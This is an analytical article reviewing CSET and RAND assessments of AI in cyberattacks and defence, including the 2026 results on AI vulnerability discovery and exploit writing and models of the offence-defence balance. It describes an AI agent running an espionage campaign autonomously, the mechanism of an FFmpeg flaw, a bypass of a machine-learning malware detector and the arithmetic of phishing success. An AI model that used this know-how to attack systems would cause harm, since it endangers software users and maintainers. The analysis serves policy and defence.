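# How CSET and RAND Judge Hype and Reality in AI-Enabled Hacking

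## CSET's 2020 forecast for AI in cyberattacks

Attackers have used software to do part of their work since the 1980s, and since 2020 two American research organisations, CSET and RAND, have studied how much artificial intelligence adds to it. CSET, the Center for Security and Emerging Technology, opened at Georgetown University in January 2019 and writes for policymakers about the security effects of new technology. RAND is a much older nonprofit institute that does a large share of its research for the US government. Neither sells security products, unlike the companies that produce much of the published evidence in this field.

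### Basic terms

Rule-based automation follows instructions that someone wrote in advance. The Morris worm of 1988, for example, copied itself from machine to machine and disabled more than 2,000 computers in 15 hours. Machine learning software improves at a measurable task by learning from data or from trial and error. *Automating Cyber Attacks* (Buchanan, Bansemer and colleagues, 2020), CSET's first long study of the subject, illustrates the difference with password guessing. A rule-based program tries dictionary words and swaps "S" for "$" as programmed, while a learning program works out likely patterns from common passwords. The hand-written rules do better when the learning program gets only a few guesses, because it then has too little to learn from. In reinforcement learning, a branch of machine learning, a system tries actions in an environment and learns which ones earn reward,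 as when a program learns the video game Pong from the score.

The kill chain is the sequence of steps in an attack, from choosing a target to achieving the goal. A spy after a weapons design might pick a contractor, trick an employee into opening a file, move through the network to the right server and copy the drawings. A vulnerability is a flaw that weakens a system's security, such as a mistake in how a browser reads web addresses, and an exploit is code that takes advantage of it. Command and control is the channel through which attackers direct code they have placed on a victim's machine. One Russian group hid its commands inside photographs on a public website. A penetration test is an authorised attack, such as when a bank hires specialists to break into its own network and list the weak points.

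Two further terms come from later work. Uplift is how much access to AI improves a person's performance, for instance the extra steps of an attack that a novice completes with a chatbot's help. *Machine Learning and Cybersecurity* (Musser and Garriott, 2021) applied the historical standard to defensive tools, which requires a technology to leave defenders better off than they were in the past, not just better off than they would be without it. A new spam filter fails that test if spammers have improved faster than filters have.

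An autonomous intrusion is an attack that an AI system plans and carries out from start to finish without human direction, though analysts draw the line in different places. In September 2025, the Washington think tank CNAS (2025) still listed automation of the full kill chain among the developments that could favour attackers. Two months later, the AI company Anthropic reported an espionage campaign in which an AI agent carried out operations by itself. *The Emergence of Autonomous Cyber Attacks*, a memo on the case from the policy institute IAPS, describes it as apparently the first public example of such an attack on well-defended targets.

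### The kill chain before machine learning

In a research agenda that CSET released in May 2020, Ben Buchanan recommended a thorough study of how machine learning could change the kill chain, the sequence of steps in a cyberattack. "Automating Cyber Attacks: Hype and Reality," which he published that November with John Bansemer, Dakota Cary, Jack Lucas and Micah Musser, follows up on that recommendation. Its first half lists what rule-based automation already did at each of six steps and barely discusses machine learning. The steps follow a model that Lockheed Martin researchers published in 2010, which the report acknowledges makes attacks look tidier and more linear than they are.

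Reconnaissance, in which attackers choose and study a target, was already largely automated. Free scanning tools have existed since the late 1990s, and strangers constantly scan most devices on the internet. Attackers also had ready-made tools for weaponization, in which they match an exploit to a flaw in the target. One popular toolkit lists thousands of exploits with a grade for each and can select among them.

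The toolkits did not invent new exploits, however. To find an unknown vulnerability, people ran fuzzers, programs that feed a piece of software many inputs until it crashes, and then studied the crashes themselves. Buchanan and colleagues therefore wrote that people still did most of the work of writing new exploits. They could have put this less firmly, given the Cyber Grand Challenge, a contest that the US defence research agency DARPA held in 2016. Ko (2020), in *Cyber Autonomy*, describes how automated systems in the contest found and corrected flaws in their own software and attacked their competitors' machines. Attacking machines in a contest differs from attacking a company network, but the contest is a relevant precedent that the CSET report does not discuss.

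Delivery, or getting the code onto the victim's machine, depended mostly on deceiving people. The report cites a 2019 Verizon study, which found that more than 90 percent of the malicious code detected at the median company had arrived by email. The study also found that 78 percent of attackers engaged in espionage used spearphishing, deceptive messages aimed at a particular person. Spearphishing was largely manual even in bulk campaigns, such as Russian military intelligence's 2016 operation against senior Democrats, which used more than 9,000 links.

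Command and control had become much harder to block. Early malicious code used fixed channels, which defenders could shut once they found them. Conficker, a 2008 worm, generated 250 possible new channels a day, and later versions let infected machines relay orders to one another. Worms had been pivoting, or moving from the first compromised machine to others, since 1988. Automating this step could also defeat the attacker's purpose. Conficker spread so widely that when the infected machines all contacted a criminal website on a set date, the traffic brought the site down. Nobody used the worm for a meaningful operation afterwards.

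The last step, actions on objective, ranged from fully automatic to almost entirely manual. NotPetya, a 2017 Russian worm, encrypted computers around the world without anyone choosing individual targets. Chinese hackers who had gained access to plans for the C-17 cargo aircraft could not tell which files mattered, so they sent lists of thousands of files to Su Bin, an aviation expert living in Canada, who marked the ones worth copying.

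### Two attacks on Ukraine's power grid

Industrial equipment had long seemed too varied and obscure for this kind of automation, so Buchanan and colleagues gave special weight to two attacks on Ukraine's electricity supply. In December 2015 intruders cut power to about 225,000 customers of three regional companies for several hours. *Analysis of the Cyber Attack on the Ukrainian Power Grid* (2016), by the security training institute SANS and the American grid's information-sharing centre, E-ISAC, found that malicious code helped the attackers get in and slowed the repair. The attackers caused the outage itself by operating the control software directly. Buchanan and colleagues add that each substation needed its own human operator, and that video of the event suggests the intruders were partly working out what to do as they went.

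In December 2016, a program named CRASHOVERRIDE, or Industroyer, cut power in the area around Kyiv. It could find the controls of circuit breakers and toggle them on and off. According to CCDCOE's *Industroyer*, an entry in a case collection kept by a NATO-affiliated centre in Tallinn, the attack was fully automated. The code acted at a preset time, and the area lost about a fifth of its electricity consumption for more than an hour. CISA's *CrashOverride Malware* (2017), a US government alert, warned that the program could run independently of its initial command and control. Buchanan and colleagues called the attack perhaps the most powerful sign yet of where automation was heading, because its makers could adapt the code to grids in other countries.

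But the automated attack did less damage than the manual one. Power came back after just over an hour, compared with up to six hours in 2015, according to SecurityWeek's *Russian Hackers Behind Ukraine Power Outage May Have Sought More Damage*. Coding errors made an attempt to disable protective equipment fail, and the attackers reached fewer control systems than they wanted. Dragos, the industrial security company that reconstructed the event, thinks they wanted to cause physical destruction. The CSET report relies on analyses from 2017 and leaves this failure out. It also gives little detail on how much of the kill chain the program covered. As Robert Lee of Dragos pointed out in Recorded Future's *CRASHOVERRIDE*, people still had to run an operation to put the code in place, so the automation applied to the final step.

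Later attacks on the same grid did not use steadily more elaborate automated weapons either. In April 2022, Ukrainian defenders stopped a new version of the program before it could shut down any substations, according to Help Net Security's *Sandworm hackers tried (and failed) to disrupt Ukraine’s power grid* (2022). That October, the same Russian group, Sandworm, did cause an outage. Proska, Wolfram and colleagues (2023) found in *Sandworm Disrupts Power in Ukraine Using a Novel Attack Against Operational Technology* that the group had used a program already installed in the victim's control system, which probably saved it time and resources.

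### What machine learning might add

The second half of the CSET report sorts machine learning into four kinds for policymakers. The report acknowledges that the grouping is loose.

Supervised learning works from labelled examples, such as thousands of emails marked as spam or not spam. It showed the most promise for ranking vulnerabilities. The Exploit Prediction Scoring System, which was trained on data from antivirus companies, predicts which flaws attackers are likely to exploit. Defenders using it could reach the same level of security while fixing 76 percent fewer flaws than they would with an older severity scale. Attackers could use the same predictions to find potent flaws that defenders would probably leave unfixed.

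CSET uses "adversarial learning" more broadly than specialists do, to mean systems that learn by trying to beat another system. Some fuzzers already worked in roughly this way, keeping the inputs that caused odd behaviour and varying them further. In 2016, researchers produced malicious code that altered itself repeatedly until antivirus software no longer recognised it. CSET expected adversarial learning to help attackers find vulnerabilities and avoid detection.

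CSET expected the earliest effects to come from generative learning, which produces new text, sound or images, and to appear in spearphishing. GPT-3, the language model that OpenAI released in 2020, could imitate a writer after seeing a few samples. Better machine translation would remove the clumsy phrasing that gives foreign phishing emails away. A criminal had already used a clone of a chief executive's voice in 2019 to persuade an employee to transfer $243,000. CSET judged that even a system that did only 80 percent of the work of writing a spearphishing email would be worth adopting.

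Their numbers come from SNAP_R, a program that writes a tweet to suit its recipient and attaches a link. Seymour and Tully tested it on 90 Twitter users and reported a success rate between 30 and 66 percent (*Weaponizing data science for social engineering*, 2016). Bossetta sent tweets from an adapted version to 138 politically active users before Twitter restricted his account, and 27 of them (20 percent) clicked the link (*A Simulated Cyberattack on Twitter*, 2018).

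The CSET report quotes Bossetta's 20 percent click rate but gives only the upper figure, 66 percent, from Seymour and Tully's earlier test. The missing lower figure matters because Seymour and Tully compared their results with 5 to 14 percent for mass phishing and 45 percent for spearphishing by hand. On that comparison, their program clearly beat mass phishing but may have done better or worse than a person writing each message. Bossetta's result is well below the human figure. The comparison is rough because the other rates came from different campaigns against different people. Bossetta's link also led to a harmless survey, so his clicks measure gullibility, not successful break-ins. Still, his text generator did little more than recombine words from each target's recent tweets, and one person in five clicked. That is decent evidence for the forecast about scale, but much weaker evidence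 that machines wrote better bait than people.

### Why most attackers would not bother

Even so, Buchanan and colleagues forecast that most attackers would not use machine learning in the near term. They argued that attackers are generally rational and will change methods only for something simpler, cheaper or more effective. NotPetya did billions of dollars of damage with a common tool for stealing credentials and a known vulnerability. A state that wanted the same result had no obvious reason to build a machine learning system. Sandworm's choice of tools in October 2022 fits this argument better than it fits the report's interpretation of CRASHOVERRIDE.

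Learning systems also brought difficulties. A learning system needs a single measurable objective, whereas an intruder has to balance speed against stealth and may change plans halfway. Defenders can fool the system by tampering with the data it learns from or feeding it deceptive inputs, and it may then fail unpredictably. Expertise was also scarce, since fewer people understood machine learning than hacking, very few understood both, and technology companies were competing hard for the same researchers.

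The scarcity of data is the most interesting of these obstacles because it is circular. Suppose an attacker wants a system that disguises its messages as a company's normal network traffic. The system has to learn from records of that traffic, which sit inside the company's network. To get them, the attacker must first break in, and an attacker who has broken in often has enough access to do without the system. The defender already has the records. This gave Buchanan and colleagues a reason to think that some uses of machine learning would be easier for defenders, although they declined to say that the technology as a whole favoured either side.

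The argument is convincing for network traffic and less so for phishing. According to CSET, a large machine-written campaign would seem to need internal emails showing who writes to whom and how. But the report also describes GPT-3 copying a style from a handful of examples, and SNAP_R worked from public tweets. A model that has already learned to write from public text needs far less data from its victim, so the need for internal data was already starting to weaken for phishing when the report came out.

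Buchanan and colleagues thought the obstacles might not last. Ready-made exploit kits had once opened hacking to people with limited skills, and they thought learning-based tools might spread the same way. They expected attackers to hold back from machine learning only while older methods kept working and machine learning stayed hard to use. In the meantime, they expected states that could pay for the data and specialists to gain the most, and they urged the United States to develop such tools early.

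### Command and control as a bar for autonomy

The report doesn't formally define an autonomous attack, but its discussion of command and control contains something close to a test. According to the report, most operations will keep a command and control channel until attackers can "automate reliably the essential elements of their operation". Attackers need the channel because unexpected things happen and someone has to decide what to do next. If they can do without it, their code can handle those events on its own.

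An advantage of this early bar for autonomy is that investigators can often establish whether malicious code was taking orders, which is easier than judging how clever it was. The word "reliably" is important, however, because code can run without orders and still not work as intended. The Morris worm had no command and control, because a channel would have slowed it down and helped investigators find its author. It did far more damage than he seems to have intended, and he had no means of stopping it. CRASHOVERRIDE comes closer to the bar because it could operate the breakers without live instructions, but people first had to bring it to the right place, and part of it did not work.

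The test can also miss real autonomy, because a channel can stay open throughout an attack in which no human makes a decision. A spy needs a channel to retrieve stolen files, and a cautious attacker may want one as a fail-safe even for code that rarely needs help. Buchanan and colleagues acknowledged both uses and expected attackers with a high tolerance for risk to be the most likely to drop the channel. According to CSET's summary of his testimony, Buchanan had also told a House subcommittee that AI would not replace the human element in cyber operations.

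### The exception for reinforcement learning

CSET thought reinforcement learning was the technique that might prove its forecast wrong. Reinforcement learning does not depend on a stock of past examples, so it offers a way around the shortage of data, and it can find strategies that no human has tried. AlphaZero, a program from Google's DeepMind, had reached superhuman play in chess, shogi and Go by playing against itself. A network intrusion resembles the more complex video games in that the attacker sees only part of the environment and must choose each move in light of the last one. CSET thought such a system might eventually do the on-the-spot reasoning that still required a human operator.

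There was little practical evidence in 2020. Research on programs that plan a path through a network went back to at least 2005, but many of them needed complete knowledge of the target or exact success rates for each exploit. Newer programs could work without a map of the network. Deep Exploit, a penetration testing system, combined reinforcement learning with existing tools to study a server, get code onto it and move further into the network. The computation needed to make good decisions rose quickly with the number of machines and exploits, which CSET considered a serious but probably temporary problem.

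CSET based its warning mainly on how badly experts had predicted progress in games. Some had expected AI to need another decade to beat the best human Go players, but DeepMind achieved it in less than two years. Observers then predicted that the video game StarCraft II would take five years, and a DeepMind system reached grandmaster level eighteen months later. Given this record, CSET wrote that it would be "imprudent to rule out" a usable reinforcement learning system for attackers within the next few years. The report also calls the potential impact speculative, places it in the medium to long term and says its timing cannot be predicted. These passages are compatible, since the first concerns what might happen and the second what CSET thought likely, but readers could take quite different levels of urgency from them.

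Reinforcement learning is also easier to apply to games than to hacking, because a game has fixed rules and a score, and a program can lose millions of times without consequence. An intruder who makes a clumsy move may alert the defender and lose access for good, so the program has to learn in a simulation. Buchanan and colleagues wrote that two developments would speed up the technique, realistic simulation of large networks and better performance in very complex environments. They did not know how much detail a useful simulation would require. Attackers could practise on their own systems if it needed only typical machines, traffic and trust relationships, but if it needed close knowledge of the particular target, they would have to break in first to collect it. Reinforcement learning would then have the same circular problem as the other methods.

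## The 2021 report on machine learning in cyber defence

In June 2021, seven months after its study of attacks, CSET published a companion report on defence. Musser and Garriott surveyed how machine learning could help protect networks. They excluded counter-attack, or hacking back at an intruder, because its legal status is often unclear. The report is therefore not a forecast about autonomous attackers, although attackers could also use many of the tools it covers. Musser and Garriott thought automated penetration testing would most obviously interest attackers, who already used penetration testers' software. The report cites a count in which two such products, Cobalt Strike and Metasploit, accounted for a quarter of all command and control servers for malicious code in 2020.

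Musser and Garriott also set aside cost, privacy law and industrial control systems. They called their conclusions preliminary and "not predictive", since much would depend on what attackers and defenders chose to invest in. The report still makes several judgments about the near future that readers can check against later events.

### Two standards of success

Musser and Garriott also use a counterfactual standard, which compares the world as it is with one that lacks machine learning but is otherwise the same. Practitioners care about this standard because they have to deal with whatever threats exist today. A policymaker who wants to know whether the country is becoming safer needs the historical standard. Musser and Garriott call a technology transformative only if it meets the historical standard, either by reducing the number of threats that need a human response and keeping that number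 down, or by meaningfully changing how defenders work.

Spam filtering shows how the two standards differ. The earliest filters blocked mail from known bad addresses or mail containing words such as "free", and often blocked legitimate messages too. Around 2002, computer scientists proposed filters that learn from labelled mail. These filters count how often each word appears in spam and in legitimate mail, and turn the counts into probabilities. Suppose half the messages in a sample are spam, including 90 percent of those containing "refinance" and 80 percent of those containing "guarantee". If the words occur independently within each kind of mail, the probability that a message containing both is spam is (0.9 × 0.8) / (0.9 × 0.8 + 0.1 × 0.2), or about 97 percent. The filter blocks the message if that probability exceeds a preset threshold.

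Email at today's scale would be nearly unusable without such filters, so they easily pass the counterfactual test. But their core method has changed little since the early 2000s, and Musser and Garriott concluded that learning-based detection had mostly let defenders keep pace with a growing number of threats. That falls short of the historical standard, though the verdict depends on the starting date. Compared with 2001, learning filters spared people a great deal of junk email and changed how email companies worked. The argument that filters fall short is stronger for the later refinements, the ones vendors were advertising in 2021.

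### Ratings for each stage of defence

The report divides defence into four stages, adapted from a framework by NIST, the US standards agency. Prevention means finding and fixing weaknesses before an attack. Detection means noticing an attack. Response and recovery means stopping it and restoring the system. Active defence covers efforts to deceive, study or identify attackers. Musser and Garriott gave each task one rough rating for its importance and another for how far new machine learning could transform it. Their ratings for the first three stages were as follows.

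| Stage | Task | Importance | Transformative potential |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prevention | Fuzzing | High | Medium-high |
| Prevention | Penetration testing | High | Medium-high |
| Prevention | Sorting bug reports | Medium | Medium |
| Prevention | Assessing the severity of vulnerabilities | Medium | Medium-low |
| Detection | Accurate detection | High | Low |
| Detection | Prioritising alerts | Medium-high | Medium |
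| Detection | Hardening detectors against deceptive inputs | Medium-high | Medium-low |
| Response and recovery | Engaging an attacker | High | Medium-low |
| Response and recovery | Moving target defence | High | Medium-high |

The rating for fuzzing rested on recent progress. Mayhem, the system that won DARPA's Cyber Grand Challenge in 2016, used no machine learning to discover vulnerabilities. It combined a conventional fuzzer with symbolic execution, a technique that works out from a program's logic which inputs could crash it. Fuzzers that learn from their successful inputs came later. One of them, NeuFuzz, found three times as many crash-causing inputs as an adapted version of a well-known open-source fuzzer. That is good evidence that NeuFuzz is efficient but weaker evidence that it improves security, because many inputs can trigger the same flaw and attackers cannot exploit every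 crash.

Penetration testing had more obvious room for improvement. A test by human specialists can cost tens of thousands of dollars and take weeks, while a tool such as Metasploit runs through a list of known exploits without a strategy. Reinforcement learning agents could devise plausible strategies, and they learned reasonably quickly if they first watched a few tests led by humans. But researchers typically confined them to simulated networks of about ten machines with few exploits, and the rising cost of computation that CSET had noted in 2020 was still an obstacle to simulating larger ones. Given this evidence, a medium-high rating was largely a bet that someone would find a cheaper way to simulate large networks.

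Accurate detection, the use that vendors and the press promoted most, got the lowest rating in the table. Musser and Garriott cite a 2018 review of several dozen experiments on recognising known kinds of attack. It found that deep learning, the many-layered neural networks behind most recent advances in AI, was not reliably more accurate than decades-old methods. By one estimate, about three quarters of the field's most-cited papers from the previous decade relied on outdated datasets from 1998 to 2000 or variants of them. Systems that learn what normal traffic looks like and flag departures from it struggle when normal traffic changes, as many businesses discovered in 2020 when millions of employees suddenly began working from home.

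Machine learning systems can also give attackers new openings. The security company Cylance sold a product that used machine learning to recognise malicious files. The product apparently also blocked some legitimate games, so the company added a second model that let a file through if it closely resembled an approved game. In 2019, friendly hackers attached a string from the game Rocket League to malicious files, which then got past the product nearly 90 percent of the time. The original model seems not to have had this weakness. The case is therefore better evidence of the difficulty of turning a model into a product than of a flaw in machine learning itself, but it still matters to defenders because they have to buy products.

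For response and recovery, the ambitious goal was a system that understands an attack in progress and chooses how to fight it. Musser and Garriott knew of no significant research showing that machine learning could do this for many types of attack. They saw more progress in moving target defence, in which defenders rearrange a network during an attack to impede the intruder. In one simulation, an agent with incomplete information could restore suspect machines to their factory settings. Each reset carried a penalty, so the agent had to learn when a suspicion was strong enough to justify one. The simulated networks were again far simpler than real ones.

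The case for active defence rested more on wider access to its tools than on technical progress. Perhaps a quarter of organisations used honeypots, fake systems that lure intruders, or related tools, while more than 90 percent used antivirus software. If machine learning made realistic honeypots cheap, attackers would have to worry about them on many more networks, which could change their behaviour more than another improvement in antivirus software. Language models could similarly mass-produce decoy documents. Before the 2017 French election, Emmanuel Macron's campaign forged emails to confuse Russian hackers, who could not easily tell them from real ones. By contrast, identifying programmers by their coding style got a low rating for transformative potential, because attackers borrow code and often work in teams.

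### Four conclusions and a caveat

Musser and Garriott drew four conclusions. Machine learning would keep improving detection gradually, but it would also bring new weaknesses. It was making progress at the other three stages, but some of the most exciting uses there still needed major breakthroughs. Gains for the industry as a whole would be incremental, and the largest changes might come from making neglected defences available to more organisations. Finally, machine learning was unlikely to shift the overall balance towards attackers or defenders, though particular uses could favour one side.

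They added that a fundamental breakthrough, such as cheaper simulation of complicated networks, could change the outlook. They thought tools might one day automate whole stages of defence at once, but considered this a remote prospect in the near to medium term. The caveat is reasonable, but it makes the forecast hard to refute. They described the necessary breakthroughs as having "uncertain likelihood" and did not say how many years the near or medium term covered, so a policymaker in 2021 could not tell how much weight to give the caveat.

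Language models produced the breakthrough that mattered most for finding vulnerabilities, but Musser and Garriott expected them mainly to generate text, such as phishing messages, decoy documents and replies that trick scammers into identifying themselves. They also discussed simpler language tools that process bug reports and criminal forums, and methods that compare the style of source code. But their discussion of how machines might discover vulnerabilities concerns fuzzers and penetration testing agents. They did not consider using a language model to look for possible flaws in a program's code and run the program to check them.

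### What Anthropic reported in April 2026

Anthropic announced a model that works in this way, Claude Mythos Preview, on 7 April 2026. It initially limited access to selected companies and open-source developers through a programme called Project Glasswing, so that they could fix their software before similar models became widely available. Carlini, Cheng and colleagues (2026), in *Assessing Claude Mythos Preview’s cybersecurity capabilities*, describe how they placed a program and its source code in an isolated container and asked the model to find a vulnerability. The model read the code, ran the program to test for suspected flaws, and then either reported finding nothing or described a flaw and included a demonstration. Many copies worked in parallel on different files, beginning with those the model had ranked most likely to contain interesting bugs. Another copy then checked whether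 each reported flaw was real and important.

A flaw in FFmpeg, a widely used video library, shows how this differs from fuzzing. When FFmpeg decodes a common video format, it divides each frame into numbered slices and keeps a table of which slice each block of the picture belongs to. It marks blocks that belong to no slice with the number 65,535. Ordinary videos use only a handful of slices per frame, so no slice reaches that number. But an attacker can build a frame with 65,536 slices, the last of which is numbered 65,535. The decoder then treats a nonexistent neighbouring block as part of that slice and writes outside the memory it should use. Fuzzers and human reviewers had missed the flaw for 16 years. Random changes to a video file are unlikely to produce such a frame, but someone reading the code can notice that a slice could get the number reserved for unassigned blocks. Carlini and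 colleagues thought the flaw would be hard to turn into a working exploit.

AI could already find serious flaws before Mythos. In March 2026, *Partnering with Mozilla to improve Firefox's security* (Ben Asher, Lucas and colleagues, 2026) reported that an earlier model, Claude Opus 4.6, had found 22 vulnerabilities in the Firefox browser in two weeks. Firefox's developer, Mozilla, rated 14 of them high severity. The larger change in April was in writing exploits. Opus 4.6 had turned flaws in Firefox's JavaScript engine into working exploits only twice in several hundred attempts, but Mythos Preview did so 181 times when Carlini and colleagues repeated the experiment. They also ran the models once on each of roughly 7,000 entry points into open-source software. Mythos Preview took full control of execution in ten fully patched targets, while Opus 4.6 did so in none.

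The search also cost little compared with hiring human specialists. A thousand runs on OpenBSD, an operating system known for its security, cost less than $20,000 in total and found several dozen flaws. One was 27 years old and let an attacker crash machines remotely.

Outsiders could check little of this in April. Over 99 percent of the flaws were still unpatched, so Anthropic withheld the details and published cryptographic fingerprints that could be compared with later disclosures. But it hired outside contractors to review 198 reports, and they gave the same severity rating as the model for 89 percent of them.

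### The dispute over Mythos

Much of the argument that followed did not separate whether AI had become good at finding vulnerabilities from whether Mythos was much better than existing tools. Daniel Stenberg, the lead developer of curl, a data-transfer program with more than twenty billion installations, was sceptical only about Mythos. *Mythos finds a curl vulnerability* (Stenberg, 2026) describes a Mythos analysis of curl that he received in May, which listed five "confirmed" vulnerabilities. His security team accepted one, of low severity, and judged three to be false positives and one to be an ordinary bug. He concluded that the hype had been "primarily marketing".

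But curl was a hard test because it is among the most heavily audited programs of its kind, and other AI tools had already prompted 200 to 300 fixes in the previous eight to ten months. Stenberg considered AI analysers significantly better at finding security flaws than any traditional ones, although they found new instances of familiar errors rather than new kinds. His experience undercuts Anthropic's account of how much Mythos differed from other AI tools. It also suggests that the 2021 rating of medium-high was too low for AI in general.

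Reuters' *Analysis-Fears of unfettered hacking spurred by Anthropic's Mythos AI model overstated* (2026) reported that early fears of a surge in hacking were looking overstated a month after the model's release. Practitioners told the agency that the model was better at finding flaws, but that access to it would not immediately enable attacks that had been out of reach. One researcher with early access said that it found more flaws than its predecessors with less careful instructions, but that the real difficulty was validating, prioritising and fixing them without breaking systems. The risk was not purely hypothetical, however, as the same article mentions Google's announcement that it had caught a major cybercrime group using AI to discover an unknown flaw for a planned mass attack.

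Microsoft's experience was closer to Anthropic's account. In August, Techdirt republished a ProPublica investigation based partly on a recording of an internal Microsoft meeting in May. A manager at the meeting was asked whether Mythos had lived up to the hype and said yes. A slide listed 90 "critical" and 141 "important" bugs that the model had found in April alone in SharePoint, Microsoft's collaboration software. The manager was talking to colleagues who had to fix the bugs, and had little reason to exaggerate. The results may differ from curl's mostly because earlier searches had left more easy-to-find bugs in SharePoint.

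### Evidence from later in 2026

By autumn it was clear that the advance did not depend on one model. Anthropic's *Launching an opt-in vulnerability-finding service for open-source software* (2026) reports that language models found under 20 percent of the vulnerabilities in CyberGym, an academic benchmark, at the start of 2025 and over 85 percent in 2026. The security firm Aisle, which combines its own AI tools with human engineers, found 35 of curl's published vulnerabilities in about a year. *A curl audit by Aisle* (Stenberg, 2026) reports that this was more than any other group or individual had ever found in curl.

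Patching went much more slowly. As of 22 May, Anthropic had reported 1,596 vulnerabilities to open-source projects and knew of patches for 97 (Coopersmith, 2026, *Anthropic's coordinated vulnerability disclosure dashboard*). By 2 November, it had reported 5,087 and counted 629 as patched (Anthropic, 2026). Its models had produced 37,966 candidate vulnerabilities. Outside security firms had reviewed 6,376 of them and confirmed 94.2 percent as real. This rate does not cover the other 31,590 candidates, and it includes duplicates and flaws that the people who maintain the code do not intend to fix. Anthropic calls the number of patches a more reliable measure of impact, though a lagging one.

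The harshest assessment came from VulnCheck, a company that sells vulnerability data. Its *After 7-months, Glasswing Overwelms Maintainers with Underwhelming Findings* (2026) credits Anthropic with 442 entries in the public catalogue of vulnerabilities, about 0.5 percent of the year's total, and found that attackers had exploited only two. The low number doesn't show that the flaws were harmless, because a programme that aims to fix flaws before attackers learn of them should produce few exploited ones. VulnCheck also counts only 217 fixes. KIberblick's *Glasswing* (2026), a German comparison of the two sets of figures, traces that number to a status label in Anthropic's ledger, and the label leaves out most of the 629 patches.

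The criticism of severity ratings is more persuasive. According to KIberblick, Claude rated 91.5 percent of findings as critical or high, while maintainers gave those ratings to 51.3 percent. Maintainers know how people use their software, so their opinion should carry more weight than the contractors' agreement in April. Still, maintainers rated about half of the findings as critical or high. A Google analysis described by Kovacs (2026), in *Google: AI Is Changing the Pace and Profile of Vulnerability Discovery*, also found that AI-discovered vulnerabilities were more likely to let an attacker run code on a machine remotely, which is among the worst things a flaw can allow.

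AI vulnerability discovery meets the 2021 definition of "transformative" in one of the two possible ways, by changing how defenders work. It has not reduced the number of threats that need a human response, and for many maintainers it has increased it. According to KIberblick, curl began taking reports of low and medium severity only in public in late October because of the "avalanche" it was receiving. On 5 November, Anthropic's scanning service sent the project 45 alleged vulnerabilities in a single email, 44 of which the service rated as low severity (Stenberg, 2026, *curl on OSS-Scanner*). By VulnCheck's count four days later, curl had published 34 of the reports. It had rejected 19 of those as vulnerabilities, confirmed six, all of low severity, and still had nine to assess.

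## Whether AI favours attackers or defenders

Musser and Garriott expected no clear advantage for either side, but their ratings could not show how large a gain on one side would cancel a gain on the other. CSET's next paper, *Will AI Make Cyber Swords or Shields?* (Lohn and Jackson, 2022), tried to answer such questions with simple mathematical models of phishing, vulnerability discovery and the race between patching and exploitation. Lohn and Jackson took typical values from earlier studies, changed those that AI might affect and recalculated the results. They considered the models too uncertain for precise predictions and hoped mainly to make people state their assumptions.

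### A model of phishing

The phishing model assumes that an attacker wants to compromise at least one account in an organisation without alerting its defenders. A single alert ends the campaign, because defenders can use the links or technical details in one message to find all the others. Each extra message therefore raises both the chance of a click and the chance of discovery.

Suppose each recipient clicks with probability c, software flags each message with probability a, and each recipient reports it with probability h. The probability that a campaign of N messages gets at least one click and raises no alarm is

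(1 − (1 − c)^N) × ((1 − a)(1 − h))^N

The left-hand part rises as the attacker sends more messages and the right-hand part falls, so there is a best number to send. To model attacks without AI, Lohn and Jackson used a click rate of 3 percent, the median across organisations, with 1 percent for software alerts and 1.5 percent for human reports. The attacker should then send 26 messages and has a 28 percent chance of success. If AI-written messages work as well as carefully tailored emails, the click rate rises to 30 percent, and the attacker needs only nine messages for an 84 percent chance of success. If software also starts flagging a quarter of the messages, the best number drops to two and the chance of success returns to 28 percent.

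The 84 percent figure does not match the human report rate of 1.5 percent that the published table lists for that case. The formula gives 84 percent only with a rate of 0.5 percent. At 1.5 percent, the attacker would do best by sending eight messages and would succeed 77 percent of the time, so the general finding still holds.

Lohn and Jackson noted that a person could easily write nine emails. They concluded that AI might change little for organisations that skilled attackers already target, and more for those that had never been worth the effort. The weak point in their model is the assumption that one report exposes the whole campaign. A machine can easily vary the wording, sender and link of every message, which would make the messages harder for defenders to connect. Large campaigns would then be less risky, and AI would help the attacker more than it does in the model.

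### Finding flaws and fixing them

In the model of vulnerability discovery, the rate of new discoveries at time t is proportional to t^(−b), where a larger b means a faster decline. Lohn and Jackson used a b of 3 for fuzzers, so a fuzzer that has run ten times as long finds new flaws at a thousandth of the earlier rate. For groups of people who search separately and pool their results, b is about 0.4, so the same tenfold increase in search time leaves the rate at about 40 percent of what it was.

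If b is above 1, the total number of flaws a method can find is finite, so a faster tool helps developers find and fix them all, perhaps before release. If b is below 1, the total keeps growing, and a faster search keeps turning up flaws for attackers to use and defenders to repair. Lohn and Jackson therefore favoured faster tools over more creative ones, which they thought might do more harm than good.

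Anthropic's Mythos appears to be creative in this sense, since it found flaws that fuzzers had missed for years. But a creative tool does harm only if attackers can exploit the flaws it finds before defenders patch them.

In the data behind the patching model, about 80 percent of vulnerabilities had a patch by the day they were publicly disclosed. Attackers had exploits for about half of vulnerabilities within 50 days. Installing patches took much longer, and after 100 days only about half of all machines had patches for half of all vulnerabilities. Log4Shell, a flaw in very widely used software, shows the pattern. The software's developer, Apache, learned of the flaw on 24 November 2021 and had a patch ready when it announced the flaw on 9 December, but many systems were still vulnerable four months later.

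Lohn and Jackson estimated that installing patches five times faster would cut the peak share of exposed computers by about 25 percent, while writing patches instantly would cut it by only 13 percent. They also say that faster installation would reduce exposure after a hundred days by 400 percent, which is impossible as written and probably means that exposure would fall to about a fifth. If attackers and defenders could both write their code instantly, 30 percent more systems would be exposed after a hundred days than in 2022, because administrators would still take time to test and install the patches.

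That last scenario has become more realistic. According to a commentary in Fortune (2026), Mythos succeeds in creating an exploit on the first attempt 83 percent of the time. The advice to speed up installation therefore still looks sound. The low value placed on writing patches is harder to justify, because the model covers only the period after public disclosure. The backlog of unpatched flaws that Anthropic has reported to open-source projects shows that a queue can also build up before disclosure.

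### Forty-four effects and no single answer

Three models cover only a small part of cyber conflict. Lohn (2025) took a much wider view in *The Impact of AI on the Cyber Offense-Defense Balance*. The offence-defence balance, a concept from international relations, is how far technology makes attacking easier or harder than defending. Lohn collected nine arguments from the literature that attackers have the advantage in cyberspace and nine that defenders do. He added 48 propositions about the character of cyber conflict from a forthcoming paper by Jason Healey, Robert Jervis and Divyam Nandrajog. For each one, he asked what AI might change, considering systems that ranged from the fallible assistants of the time to ones limited only by mathematics and physics. He ended up with 44 expected effects.

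AI could help small organisations put standard defences in place. The main US government catalogue of security controls runs to almost 500 pages. Much of the work it prescribes is tedious rather than difficult, but a small water utility has nobody to do it. If expert-level AI became widely available, the utility's systems could be as well configured as a large bank's, and perhaps harder to attack because there are fewer of them.

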